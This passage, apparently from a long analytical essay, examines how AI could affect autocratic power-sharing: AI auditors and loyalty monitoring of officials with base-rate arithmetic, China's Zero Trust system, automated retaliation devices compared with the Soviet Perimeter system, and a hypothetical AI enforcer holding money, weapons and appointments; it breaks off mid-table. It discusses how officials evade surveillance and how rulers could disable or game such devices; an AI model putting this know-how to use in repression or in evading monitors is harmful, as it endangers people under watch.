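Hollyer and colleagues do not claim that these data prove causation. A capable state can both produce better statistics and prevent coups, and they control for income per head, which measures capability only roughly. *Why Disclose*, part of the same researchers' book, explains that autocrats may also publish figures to attract investment. Supporters reading an AI auditor's reports would face a similar ambiguity, because a missing ledger might mean theft or just an understaffed office.

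If the theory is right, the auditor's effect depends heavily on who receives its findings. Boix and Svolik's result concerns information that reaches the ruler's allies. If the same information reaches the public, the allies may become more afraid of starting a rebellion, which makes it easier for the ruler to cheat them. In the running example, visible revenue makes the ruler's promise more believable only while φ stays above 0.625. A leak that reduced φ from 0.75 to 0.6 would more than cancel the benefit.

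### Exposure without a threat

Letting supporters see what a ruler does constrains him only if they can punish him for breaking his commitments. If no rebellion can succeed, he cheats even though his allies can see it.

Myerson shows that a delayed punishment can be too weak to deter cheating. In his example, the state yields 90 a year, and a challenger appears every five years on average. The leader and his rivals have 30 captains each, and he pays his captains 75 of the 90. Ruling honestly is worth 100 to him in total. If he cheats, the whole court finds out and nobody will fight for him again, but he keeps all the revenue until the next challenger arrives, which is worth 360. He therefore cheats, even though he knows he will lose the next battle.

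The ruler keeps his promise only if the court can remove him immediately, so that he gains nothing by cheating. A better auditor cannot remove the gain from cheating for the captains, because they already know everything they need to know. Generals should refuse a ruler who offers them perfect accounts in exchange for command of their troops.

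## AI that watches supporters for disloyalty

A ruler also has trouble finding out what his supporters are planning. A general who is plotting a coup praises him in public and claims to be loyal when asked in private, just as a general who sincerely admires him would.

In *The Dictator's Dilemma*, Wintrobe (1998) argues that the more people fear a ruler, the less he knows about what they think, so a more powerful ruler has more reason to be afraid. Wintrobe illustrates this with the Roman emperor Nero, who was proudest of his lyre playing. The Greek cities that held musical contests sent him every prize they could, and some of their delegates begged him to sing after dinner, so Nero decided that only the Greeks really listened to music.

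AI monitoring might help a ruler detect disloyalty, because it could compare what supporters say with where they go, whom they meet and how they spend their money. It is less clear whether this would strengthen the power-sharing bargain. A ruler who knows his generals are loyal has no need to purge them, but if monitoring prevents generals from plotting, it also prevents them from punishing him when he cheats them.

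### Why fear makes praise uninformative

Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, turn Wintrobe's argument into a model. Their ruler wants to know whether he is popular with the public, but the same formula works for a single general. Let *p* be the probability that the general is loyal. A loyal general always professes loyalty, and a disloyal one does so with probability *q*, which rises as the regime becomes more repressive. After hearing the general profess his loyalty, the ruler should believe him with probability

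*p* / [*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*].

Suppose four in five generals are loyal. If only a quarter of the disloyal ones dare to pretend, a general who professes loyalty is loyal with probability 0.94. If all of them pretend, the probability is 0.8, the same as the ruler believed before the general spoke.

Repression doesn't necessarily make rulers less secure. In the model, a very repressive ruler can easily mobilise his security forces, so he does it whether or not there is a threat, and he survives. A moderately repressive ruler may instead gamble that the applause is sincere. Gehlbach and colleagues give the example of Nicolae Ceauşescu, the Romanian leader who in late 1989 addressed a crowd that his officials had assembled. The crowd jeered him, and he was dead within four days.

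A ruler who purges supporters because they might be a threat may purge loyal ones. If he is brutal enough, he can survive this way without knowing whom to trust, but a loyal general has little reason to rely on his promises.

### What the system would collect and do

A ruler could use an AI system to watch 200 ministers, generals and governors. It would collect records of their phone calls, travel, bank transfers, property purchases and visitors. For officers, it would also track fuel and ammunition requests and the movements of their units. A language model could read all their messages, a job that once required a large secret police force whose own loyalty was in doubt. In *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Repression*, Feldstein counts help with the loyalty of human agents among AI's main advantages for autocrats.

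The system would look for changes in each person's habits. It might detect that two commanders who used to avoid each other had visited the same hunting lodge three times, or that a minister's family had moved its savings abroad. It would combine many such signs to estimate the probability that each person was plotting. A probability above some threshold would trigger a response, such as closer surveillance, an interview, a transfer away from the capital or an arrest.

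Most of these signs have innocent explanations. The commanders may have taken up hunting. The minister may have moved his money because he fears the ruler, without planning to remove him. Mistaking fear for disloyalty is hard to avoid, because people who fear a purge take many of the same precautions as people planning a coup.

### Ten innocent people on a list of thirteen

Suppose 4 of a ruler's 200 supporters are plotting. The system catches 90 percent of plotters and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else.

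| | Plotters | Not plotting | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 3.6 | 9.8 | 13.4 |
| Not flagged | 0.4 | 186.2 | 186.6 |
| Total | 4 | 196 | 200 |

On average, the system flags about 13 people, and about 10 of them are innocent. Loyal supporters outnumber plotters 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among the loyal puts more innocent people than plotters on the list.

A clean result is much more reliable evidence of loyalty than a flag is of disloyalty. Before the test, each supporter had a 2 percent chance of being a plotter. A flag raises that chance to only 27 percent, while a clean result lowers it to about 0.2 percent.

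*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) makes the same calculation for whole populations. If ten people in a million are real threats, a system that is 99 percent accurate will flag thousands of innocent people, and the police can't investigate them all. A ruler with a list of 13 names can investigate everyone on it. But a false alarm about a general is more dangerous than one about an ordinary citizen, because the general may command a division and the citizen can seldom do much. If the general learns that he is on the list, he can't count on the ruler to work out that he is one of the ten innocent people on it, so he may plot to strike first even if he was loyal before.

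The errors also add up over time. If the system runs once a year and its mistakes are independent, a loyal supporter has a 40 percent chance of being wrongly flagged at least once in ten years. If the regime dismissed everyone flagged, loyal supporters could not count on keeping their jobs.

The ruler could raise the threshold. The system might then catch 60 percent of plotters and wrongly flag only 1 percent of the others, giving him a list of about four names, two of them innocent. But it would miss one or two of the four plotters. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this choice the autocrat's calibration dilemma, and they argue that better software can shift the trade-off but not remove it. They are right as long as prediction is imperfect, though a much more accurate system would make the dilemma much milder. With the accuracy assumed here, a ruler will probably prefer the longer list, because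 he would rather dismiss innocent supporters than risk being overthrown by a plotter the system missed.

### When monitoring protects the bargain

Some rulers break their promises to supporters out of fear rather than greed. Suppose a general's service is worth 10 to the ruler, a coup would be a loss of 100, and the ruler thinks there is a 15 percent chance that the general is plotting one. The expected value of keeping the general is 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −5, so the ruler dismisses him even though he is probably loyal.

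With the same monitoring system, a clean result would reduce the ruler's suspicion to about 2 percent. Keeping the general would then be worth about 8, and the ruler would have no reason to strike first. Of the generals he suspected this strongly before the check, he would keep about four-fifths instead of dismissing them all.

The general also benefits. If he expects the ruler to purge him on suspicion, he has a reason to prepare a conspiracy as insurance, and his preparations make the suspicion more reasonable. Proof that he is not plotting could break this cycle. Monitoring might also ease the power-sharing dilemma Paine describes, since a ruler who expected to detect a coup in advance could more readily bring a rival faction into government.

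Supporters might even volunteer for monitoring to show that they are loyal, but their consent would not mean much because anyone who refused would look disloyal.

### When monitoring destroys it

Supporters can lose out by proving their loyalty, because the ruler in Magaloni's game gives nothing to a rival who can't overthrow him. A ruler who learns from a monitoring system that nobody is plotting also learns which promises he can safely break.

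The system would weaken the threat of rebellion in any case, because it would catch some plotters in time. In the running example, monitoring that foiled half of all otherwise successful rebellions would raise the minimum δ, the patience a ruler needs to keep his word, from 0.57 to 0.73. If it foiled nine in ten, the minimum would rise to 0.93, and an honest ruler's yearly risk of overthrow would fall from 15 percent to 1.5 percent. That added safety gives the ruler a strong reason to buy the system, even though it makes his promises less believable.

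Plotters can use new technology too, but Dragu and Lupu (2020), in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, find that the government gains more from it. In their model, a government works to prevent an opposition group from organising, the group works to organise, and technology makes both easier. When the group works harder, the government has more reason to repress it. But when the government represses more, the group has less reason to work, because it is more likely to fail before it gets started. Better technology therefore leads to more preventive repression and a higher chance of stopping the opposition early.

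Dragu and Lupu write about protest movements. Their reasoning also seems to apply to a general deciding whether to approach his colleagues about a coup, and may even be stronger there, since one informer or intercepted call can doom a small conspiracy. They also warn that a fall in visible violence may mean only that governments have become better at preventing protest. An absence of coups could likewise mean only that rulers have become better at preventing them.

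The damage monitoring does depends on how supporters can punish a ruler. If their only option is a coup that takes weeks of secret preparation, a good monitoring system takes it away. If they sit on a council that can depose him by an open vote, as in Myerson's court, they may not need to conspire. But the ruler could still read their messages and, the night before the vote, arrest those likely to oppose him. To preserve the threat of removal, the system would have to monitor troops and ammunition but not the councillors' conversations.

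Monitoring is therefore most likely to help where the ruler cheats mainly because he fears a sudden coup, the supporters have an open way to remove him, and the system can't detect their discussions of doing so. It is most likely to hurt where the ruler is already strong, wants to keep more for himself and has sole use of the system. The second situation looks much more common, since the ruler usually pays for the surveillance and decides what it covers. A leader still recruiting allies might accept limits on the surveillance, for the same reason he might let them audit him.

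### What people do once they are watched

People who know what a surveillance system detects stop doing it where it is monitoring them. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe citizens who use coded language, change their routes and leave their phones at home. Senior officials have better ways to avoid detection. A general can send messages through drivers and aides, has legitimate reasons to meet other generals and move troops, and can present a rehearsal for a coup as a military exercise.

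In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, political scientist Eddie Yang argues that repression makes people hide what they think, so the data they leave behind contain less useful information and AI trained on those data performs worse. He calls this the "authoritarian data problem".

Yang tested this on censorship in China, as Farrell (2023) explains in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*. Yang took 10 million posts from the social media site Weibo and scored their political sensitivity with a model from a real Chinese social media company. The AI censored less accurately as repression increased, especially during political crises, when the government needs it most. Adding more of the same data barely helped, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people wrote more freely, improved accuracy significantly.

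A coup detector would have even fewer examples to learn from. Svolik counted only 205 removals by insiders in all the world's dictatorships over 63 years, and most of the plotters left no digital trace. There is also no uncensored website where serving generals discuss coups that could supply the missing examples. However, recent language models learn from enormous amounts of text from freer countries, which is roughly the remedy that worked in Yang's experiment. They may recognise veiled talk of a coup without having seen many examples, but they can't analyse conversations that were never recorded.

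The ruler's own prejudices can also bias the data. Farrell, Newman and Wallace argue in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that machine learning may reflect an autocrat's beliefs back at him and make them look objective. A system trained on the files of people he had already purged would learn whom he distrusts. If he had mostly purged officers from one province, the system would flag more officers from there, investigators would look harder at them and find more wrongdoing, and the new cases would seem to confirm the pattern. Farrell later described the essay's statements as plausibility claims, and he regards Yang's study as better evidence for a similar argument.

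Supporters would also learn to flatter the system. Ministers who expected it to read their emails would fill them with praise and leave out bad news. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a paper on what it calls "degenerate autocracy", models a dictator for whom repression raises the stakes of losing power. He therefore puts more weight on loyalty and less on competence, and he makes more bad decisions. A convenient loyalty score could push him further in this direction, especially if his most useful advisers were those who sometimes told him he was wrong.

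Yang's results and Dragu and Lupu's model can both be right. Dragu and Lupu assume that technology makes preventive repression easier, and Yang gives a reason to expect a smaller effect in the most repressive regimes. The practical effect is also unclear. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, note that public dissent in China has continued to rise despite one of the world's most sophisticated surveillance systems, though there might have been more dissent without it. All this evidence concerns ordinary citizens, but it suggests that AI would be more useful for tracking things a ruler's inner circle would find hard to fake, such as bank transfers and troop movements, than for measuring their sincerity.

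### What China has tried

China has gone furthest in using AI to watch its own officials, mostly to find corruption. The best-described system is Zero Trust, which the Chinese Academy of Sciences developed with the Communist Party's internal control bodies. According to Chen's *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off* (2019), it could draw on more than 150 protected government databases and map officials' relationships with family and friends. It looked for signs such as a sudden rise in savings, a new car or a relative's bid for a government contract. It then calculated the chance of corruption and alerted the authorities if that chance passed a set threshold.

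Between 2012 and the time of Chen's article, Zero Trust caught 8,721 officials for offences such as embezzlement and nepotism. Some went to prison, but most kept their jobs after a warning or minor punishment. Chen gives no figure for false alarms. A researcher on the project said the system was usually right but explained its conclusions poorly, so a human had to work closely with it.

The system's designers kept it away from powerful people by limiting it to 30 relatively poor and remote counties and cities, about 1 percent of the country's administrative area. One researcher told Chen that this was meant to avoid large-scale resistance from bureaucrats. Even so, a party disciplinary official said that nobody had supplied the data willingly, though they usually complied "with a bit of pressure". The system could expose some falsified records by comparing sources, for example by checking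 satellite images to see whether a village had built the road it was paid for. Several local governments still switched it off, and the researchers saw little hope of a national rollout.

The best-known claim to measure loyalty itself came from the Hefei Comprehensive National Science Center. In the summer of 2022, to mark the Chinese Communist Party's anniversary on 1 July, the centre publicised a device that, according to Biometric Update's *China develops face biometrics, AI tool to test Party member loyalty*, could read facial expressions and brain waves as people viewed party material. The researchers had monitored 43 party members from their own institute. Asia Financial's *China Taps AI to Gauge 'Loyalty' of Party Members*, citing The Times, reports that the announcement disappeared after a public outcry.

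The device was supposed to gauge how attentive people were to "thought and political education", but attention is an unreliable sign of loyalty. The test could fail a devoted official who had heard the lecture before and pass a plotter who had good reason to concentrate.

The authorities kept using the approach after Zero Trust. In January 2025, investigators in Zhejiang province detained Feng Jiang, an administrator of state assets, after AI flagged possible misconduct in several public tenders. He had taken bribes from bidders to pass on to members of the review committees, according to The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding*. That March, investigators in the city of Suihua used the DeepSeek language model to find fraudulent claims for old-age subsidies, as Kam (2025) reports in *AI-Powered Anti-Corruption Drive*.

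Li Yong, former general manager of the state oil company CNOOC, was a more senior target. In August 2025, a court sentenced him to 14 years in prison for bribery. *AI, big data to be deployed to fight graft* (Yang Zekun, 2026) describes how investigators compared decades of his work records with project documents and business relationships. They already had a suspect, which made their job easier than finding an unknown plotter.

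These cases concern theft and bribery, mostly by minor officials, so they are weak evidence of whether AI can detect a conspiracy among generals. But corruption charges can serve political ends. If most officials have taken a bribe at some point, a system that finds bribes gives the ruler a lawful reason to remove almost any of them.

China's leader Xi Jinping has purged most of his military high command. Between October 2023 and January 2026, five of the seven members of the Central Military Commission were removed, leaving only Xi and the discipline chief, according to Asia Society's *IBB Elite Politics* (2026). The last two removed were Zhang Youxia, the senior vice chairman, and Liu Zhenli. The authorities placed both under investigation in January 2026 for suspected violations of discipline and law. The US Congressional-Executive Commission on China (CECC) judged in *China Monitor #3*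 that their removal was apparently political.

Outsiders don't know whether AI monitoring played any part in these purges. Xi may have learned of real disloyalty, been unable to tell who was loyal, or been strong enough not to care. According to Tracking People's Daily's *What the CCDI Plenary Tells us about China's Anti-Corruption & Discipline Inspection*, the party's discipline commission still plans to root out "two-faced people" in 2026, so it evidently believes that some officials are hiding their true views.

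### The man who keeps the list

Whoever runs the monitoring system can abuse it. A security chief could delete his own name from the list of suspects and add a rival's. The low base rate of disloyalty makes this easy to hide. If ten of every thirteen names on the list are innocent, another innocent name looks like an ordinary mistake.

Local officials in China's Henan province did something similar to ordinary citizens in 2022, when a colour-coded pandemic app determined who could travel. Anastasopoulos and Lian recount that when customers of several rural banks planned to protest over their savings, officials reportedly turned the customers' codes red to keep them at home. The officials could change the software's output, so they did not need to fool it.

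A ruler might require a human to check every person the AI flags, but the checkers may not do their job. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six AI systems used for surveillance, policing and similar purposes in democracies and autocracies, and found that weak compliance by users could nullify human oversight. The ruler could instead have two rival agencies run separate systems and compare their lists. This would make it harder for one security chief to plant a name, but both agencies would still work for the ruler, who could plant names himself.

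Supporters would be better protected if each could see his own file and challenge it in front of the others. An innocent general could then explain the hunting trips or expose a forged bank transfer. But a guilty one would learn what the system had noticed and what to avoid next time.

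## Automatic retaliation that nobody can call off

Generals who learn that the ruler has jailed one of them without cause must still decide whether to punish the ruler, which may hurt them too. Suppose they hold files that would ruin him but also record what they did on his orders. The table gives invented values for each outcome.

| Outcome | Ruler | Remaining supporters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ruler keeps the bargain | 60 | 40 |
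| Ruler jails the general, files stay secret | 80 | 30 |
| Ruler jails the general, files come out | 10 | 5 |

Once the general is in jail, the others can have 30 by keeping quiet or 5 by publishing, so they keep quiet. The ruler can foresee this, so he ignores their threats and makes the arrest. But if the files would come out automatically and nobody could stop them, the ruler would get 10 by making the arrest and 60 by keeping the bargain, so he would keep it.

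The economist Thomas Schelling studied the same problem in nuclear strategy. In *The Art of Commitment*, he writes that nobody seems to doubt American troops would defend California, but he has heard Frenchmen doubt they would defend France. Announcing a willingness to fight doesn't remove this doubt, so a government has to show that it would have no choice. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) explain one way to do this with the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws away his steering wheel, the other knows that he must swerve himself to avoid a crash.

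The device can deter the ruler even if he isn't certain it would work. If it would fire with probability *q*, the arrest is worth 80 − 70*q* to him, which is less than 60 whenever *q* is above about 29 percent. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) discusses threats of this kind, which leave something to chance.

### Kahn's doomsday machine

In 1960, Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, imagined a computer linked to enough nuclear bombs to destroy the Earth (*Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine*, Air Force Magazine, 2014). If anyone attacked the United States, the bombs would go off automatically and nobody could stop them. Kahn invented the machine to dramatise what was wrong with the orthodox view that a nuclear war would be instant, automatic and total.

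Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable, according to a paper from the Hudson Institute, which he helped found. His machine is frightening and inexorable, but nobody could control it. In a passage reproduced in QuoteWise's *Herman Kahn*, he objects that a failure would kill too many people and nobody could intervene. He would also object if decision-makers could reliably control the machine, because a few individuals would then have the power of life and death over the whole world.

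A device that punishes a ruler would be far less destructive, but its designers would face the same conflict, because making it easier to stop would give the ruler less reason to fear it.

### What the Soviet Union built

The nearest real example is Perimeter, also called Dead Hand. The Soviet Union built it to guarantee retaliation even if an American attack killed the Soviet leadership. The best evidence indicates that people still had to decide whether to launch, although many accounts describe the system as fully automatic.

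Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, explains that Soviet forces physically could not carry out a launch order in peacetime. The top leaders, probably including the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, first had to issue a preliminary command, either during a crisis or after a warning of attack. This command opened the communication channels and authorised a reserve command post to order a launch under certain conditions.

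The staff of the reserve post then needed evidence that an attack had happened and that their leaders were gone. Detectors had to register nuclear explosions on Soviet territory from seismic signals and other effects, and the equipment had to confirm that the post had lost contact with the leadership and the central command post.

If these conditions held, the officers on duty could order retaliation. Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, says there were three of them in the bunker. Podvig says it is unknown how much freedom they would have had.

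The remaining steps needed few people. Command rockets would take off and broadcast the launch order and authorisation codes for 20 to 50 minutes as they flew over the missile fields. Missiles in silos could then launch without help from their crews, according to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a book Podvig edited.

The popular picture owes much to *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993). Blair wrote that once the General Staff had activated the system, it needed only a small team to carry out mechanical procedures. He also described a test on 13 November 1984, in which a command rocket relayed a launch order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which then flew towards Kamchatka. The test is good evidence that the rockets could deliver a launch order, but much weaker evidence that sensors alone could have triggered one.

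Former Soviet officials disagreed about this. Varfolomei Korobushin, a retired general of the missile forces, said in December 1992 that light, radioactivity and air pressure would trigger the system without anyone pushing a button. When his interviewer asked whether an earthquake could set it off, he replied, "The system is not on", and explained that it was only for use in a crisis. The interview appears in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995).

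Viktor Surikov, whose team designed the sensor trigger, told Hines and colleagues nine months later that the chief of the General Staff had rejected it on Korobushin's own advice. A third official, Andrian Danilevich, said the Soviets had stopped developing automatic triggers because they were too dangerous and unreliable. Burr and Savranskaya (2009) report in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* that several others insisted the trigger was deployed.

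Soviet documents favour Surikov's account. According to Podvig, they show that officials discussed an automatic mode in the 1980s, but that it had too little support among the leadership and the system never operated that way. Under the original plan, the leaders would have activated Perimeter early in a crisis, and it would have launched the command rockets unless someone told it to stop within a set time. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* notes that the planners took into account the possibility that nobody would be able to stop it.

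### A deterrent that the enemy had never heard of

The proposal for an automatic mode included telling the adversary when it was on. Instead, the Soviet Union never tried to explain even the basic principles of its command system to the United States. When Blair published his account in 1993, other specialists thought it unlikely but possible, according to The Independent. Years later, the journalist Nicholas Thompson told James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, about the system. Woolsey replied that he hoped to God the Soviets had been "more sensible than that", as ABC News reported in *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*

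A device can't deter an enemy who doesn't know about it. Perimeter was secret, so although it could have avenged an attack, it did little to prevent one. Thompson, quoted in The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), gives two reasons for the secrecy. The Soviets feared the Americans would find a way to disable the system, and they had built it "to deter themselves". A leader who is sure his country can retaliate after his death has less reason to launch missiles at the first warning, which may be false.

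A general could benefit in the same way. If he hears a rumour that the ruler will arrest him tomorrow, he has a strong reason to attempt a coup tonight, because he can't command troops from a cell. If his arrest would set off retaliation anyway, he can wait to find out whether the rumour is true. This could prevent some coups started in panic. But the ruler must know about the device, or it won't deter him from arresting the general.

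### Whether people believe automated threats

No government has openly made an automated nuclear threat in a crisis, so Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea with surveys and published early results in *Out of the Loop Again* in 2025. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, and Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Europe if the alliance uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. Putin controls the launch in one version, while in the other an AI system launches automatically if Russian sensors detect a NATO attack.

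The table shows how responses to the automated threat differed from responses to the ordinary one.

| Sample | Belief that Russia would carry out the threat | Support for defying it | Perceived risk of accidental use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 800 members of the UK public, September 2023 | 12 points higher | Lower | 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the UK public, February 2024 | Higher | Lower, but not statistically significant | Higher |
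| 117 UK Members of Parliament, October 2024 | No significant difference | 9 points lower | No significant difference |

In the first study, automating the threat raised the share of people strongly opposed to defying Putin from 11 to 20 percent, but more than 40 percent supported defying him whether or not the threat was automated. The second study used milder wording, leaving out the statement that a computer would make the final decision.

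The MPs' answers are harder to interpret. They put the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons at about 39 percent in both versions, yet they were less willing to defy the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less confident in their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have thought that an unprecedented threat would give them a better excuse for backing down.

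Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, call the effects "meaningful but modest". A real threat might be less effective, because the researchers told respondents that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on. A real adversary might lack that confirmation, since a state would be unlikely to share the system's source code, which might reveal a weakness, and could gain by bluffing.

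People may also doubt that any leader would give up so much control. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, published by AI Frontiers, notes that the United States and China agreed informally in late 2024 to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. Schwartz and Horowitz think a claim to have given up control would be more believable from an autocrat known to distrust his army. Generals who want to bind such a ruler have a different problem, because they need him to believe in a device that works against him.

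### Aiming the device at a ruler

Suppose a ruler has a council of nine supporters, and they all agree that he may arrest or dismiss a member only if six of the other eight sign the order. Every day, each member confirms in person that he is free and still in his post. If a member fails to confirm and the council has not filed a signed order, the device alerts everyone and gives them 72 hours to correct any mistake. If nobody does, it retaliates.

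The AI system could publish files about the ruler's foreign accounts and the killings he has ordered. The supporters could keep copies abroad, where he would have trouble finding them, but nobody could reverse the publication. The system could also freeze the funds that pay his guard, which would be easier to reverse, although unpaid soldiers might start looting before the money came back. Disabling the links through which he commands his troops would probably weaken him fastest, but it might leave the country undefended if a neighbour attacked while they were down.

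Most of this requires only a timer and some control over accounts and communications. AI would be more useful for recognising a disguised purge, such as a forced resignation. The scheme is speculative, but it would address two weaknesses of an ordinary rebellion. No general would have to act first and hope that the others followed, and the ruler would have only days to enjoy what he had gained.

A ruler could also use such a device against his supporters. If he died in a coup, it would publish files on every general. This would resemble the harsher punishment in Boix and Svolik's model, which makes the ruler safer but his promises less believable.

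### When the device fires by mistake

The device could fire by mistake because a member has a stroke, a network fails, or a clerk loses a signed order. If the chance of a mistaken firing is 1 percent each year, the chance of at least one in 20 years is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent.

| Yearly chance of a false trigger | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 40 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
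| 0.1% | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| 1% | 10% | 18% | 33% |
| 5% | 40% | 64% | 87% |

These figures are for one device. If each of the nine supporters had his own, with an independent 1 percent error rate, the chance of at least one false trigger in 20 years would be 84 percent.

A ruler might still accept a 1 percent risk. In the running example, an honest ruler whose supporters can't see the revenue already faces a 15 percent chance of overthrow each year. But the device would add to that danger unless his supporters trusted it enough to stop listening to challengers.

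According to Podvig, Soviet designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. If Korobushin was right that the automatic trigger stayed off outside a crisis, that would also have reduced the danger. A device with a 1 percent yearly error rate that was on for only one month a year would have less than a 2 percent chance of a false trigger in 20 years. But a ruler could time a purge for a month when the device was off, so his supporters would have to leave it on all the time.

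Human judgement can also catch mistakes. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system wrongly indicated that the United States had launched several missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, recognised the alarm as false and told his superiors. The 72-hour wait would give the council time for a similar check, but it would also give the ruler time to find the device.

Supporters can also make accidents rarer by requiring several independent signs of a purge before the device fires, but the ruler then has to suppress only one sign to stop it. If there are three, and he has a 10 percent chance of suppressing each, he will stop the device 27 percent of the time. It would still fire 73 percent of the time, well above the 29 percent needed to deter him in the earlier example. When the punishment is severe, supporters can therefore require strong evidence before the device fires and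 still discourage a purge.

### Getting around the trigger

Those odds would change if the ruler had years to prepare. He controls the buildings, the telephone network and many of the technicians, so he might disable the device long before making an arrest. He could also make the punishment harmless by moving his money, building a second radio network for his guard, or leaking forged files so that the real ones looked forged too.

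The supporters could set the device to fire if anyone tampered with it, but then a power cut or a routine repair might set it off. They would also have to decide how much to reveal. The Soviets feared that the Americans would disable Perimeter, and supporters would have even more reason to fear that a ruler would disable a device inside his own country. They might tell him what would happen after a purge but hide where they kept the files. He would then have to take their word that the files existed, unless he could inspect the arrangement.

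A ruler who can't safely arrest a general can still make him ambassador to a distant country or pressure him to retire for his health. The general might also die in a helicopter crash that could be an accident. If the device responds only to arrests, the ruler will use these methods. If it responds to every unexpected departure, it will retaliate against the ruler even when a general has a real heart attack.

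People can use discretion in doubtful cases. Podvig writes that Soviet leaders might not have retaliated after a single nuclear explosion, because they might have assumed it was an accident. A simple trigger can't use that kind of discretion. It would also protect a general who really was plotting a coup, as long as three of his eight colleagues refused to sign the order for his arrest.

Some supporters might use the device for blackmail. In Schwartz and Horowitz's scenario, Russia uses an automated threat to keep territory it has seized. A council member could go into hiding, stop confirming that he was free, and demand a ministry. In the example, the ruler would lose 50 if the device fired, so he might concede a lot to prevent it. He might also refuse, judging the threat to be a bluff because most supporters would be ruined along with him. A member who had already moved his family and money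 abroad would be more convincing.

A rival could also kidnap a general to make it look as though the ruler had purged him, and a foreign government could hack the device. Requiring several members to confirm a disappearance would make these schemes harder. But the ruler could then bribe or frighten those members into denying a real purge.

### The wish to cancel

Suppose the ruler has jailed the general and the 72 hours are running out. If the device fires, the ruler and the remaining supporters will have 15 between them. If they stop it, they will have 110. They can divide the extra 95 however they like, so both sides will want to cancel the punishment.

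The ruler can foresee this. If he and the remaining supporters can cancel the device together, he can make the arrest and then offer them a share of what they all save by cancelling, so the device deters him no better than their original threat did. Similarly, in Luo's model, a strict limit on a ruler's power survives renegotiation only if something stops the opposition from forgiving him. A device that nobody could cancel would prevent forgiveness, but it would also retaliate after a false alarm, a danger that counted against the automatic version of Perimeter.

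One compromise is to let the council cancel the retaliation only by showing that no purge had happened. The missing general would have to appear before all the members and resume his command. This would correct many mistakes without allowing the council to forgive a real purge. But it wouldn't help if the general had died naturally, and a frightened general might pretend he hadn't been purged until the danger of retaliation had passed.

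The supporters could also choose a punishment that falls mainly on the ruler, such as the loss of his private fortune. They would then have less reason to cancel it, although he could still pay them to do so. They would also have less need for an automatic device, because they could punish him themselves without ruining their own lives.

### Why simple devices suit threats

In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä considers how future AI systems might make believable commitments to one another. One way is to use a mechanism so simple that outsiders can see what it will do without understanding its builder's mind. But Leskelä warns that the builder may have arranged the mechanism's surroundings to leave a way out of the commitment.

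Leskelä expects that commitments to cooperate will usually be easier to establish than threats. Checking a complicated commitment takes effort from both sides. People will make that effort for a deal that benefits them, but they have little reason to help someone prove that he can harm them. Leskelä sees simple automatic devices as an exception. They suit destructive threats, but they handle unexpected events poorly and may be unable to represent a complex contract.

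A device that both sides install as part of a bargain differs from ordinary extortion because the ruler may want his supporters to trust it. If it helps him recruit generals who would otherwise refuse to serve, he has a reason to help them check it. He has more reason to search for and destroy a device that the generals build secretly and announce later.

Leskelä's other limitation still applies, because most of a power-sharing bargain is a complex contract. A timer can detect that a general has disappeared, but not whether his pay fell by 30 percent because oil prices collapsed, or whether the supporters had a real say in choosing the new governor. A simple device might protect a general from sudden arrest while the ruler gradually took away his income and influence. Preventing that would require an enforcer that could use judgement.

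## Giving an AI enforcer custody of money, weapons and offices

When the buyer and seller of a house don't trust each other, the buyer can pay the money into escrow, where a third party holds it until the seller has handed over the deeds. A ruler and his supporters could in principle do something similar by giving an AI enforcer control of some of the state's money, weapons and appointments, which it would release only on terms both sides had accepted.

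A device that retaliates after a purge lets the ruler control all the money, weapons and offices until he breaks his word. An escrow of power would put some of them under an enforcer's control from the start. The enforcer must be able to use judgement, because each release depends on whether somebody has kept a promise.

Singapore has a simple human version of this arrangement. Smolina notes that its constitution bars Temasek, the state investment company, from drawing on its past reserves without the president's approval. No government appears to have tried an AI version, so the one described here is hypothetical.

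### How an escrow of power might work

Suppose a ruler has promised a council of nine supporters 40 percent of the state's revenue, a say in senior appointments and safety from arbitrary arrest. Foreign oil buyers would pay into an account abroad, and the bank would release money only on the AI's signature. The AI would send 40 percent to the council members and the rest to the ruler, who could spend it as he liked.

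The generals would keep their commands, and units on the border would keep their ammunition. But the AI would control the electronic locks on the depots around the capital and the codes that authenticate orders to move troops. It would also maintain the register of senior posts. A minister or commander not listed in it would get no salary, codes or access to government computers.

Most government business would go ahead without the AI's consent. The table lists the acts that would need it.

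| Act | Condition for consent | What the AI can withhold |
| --- | --- | --- |
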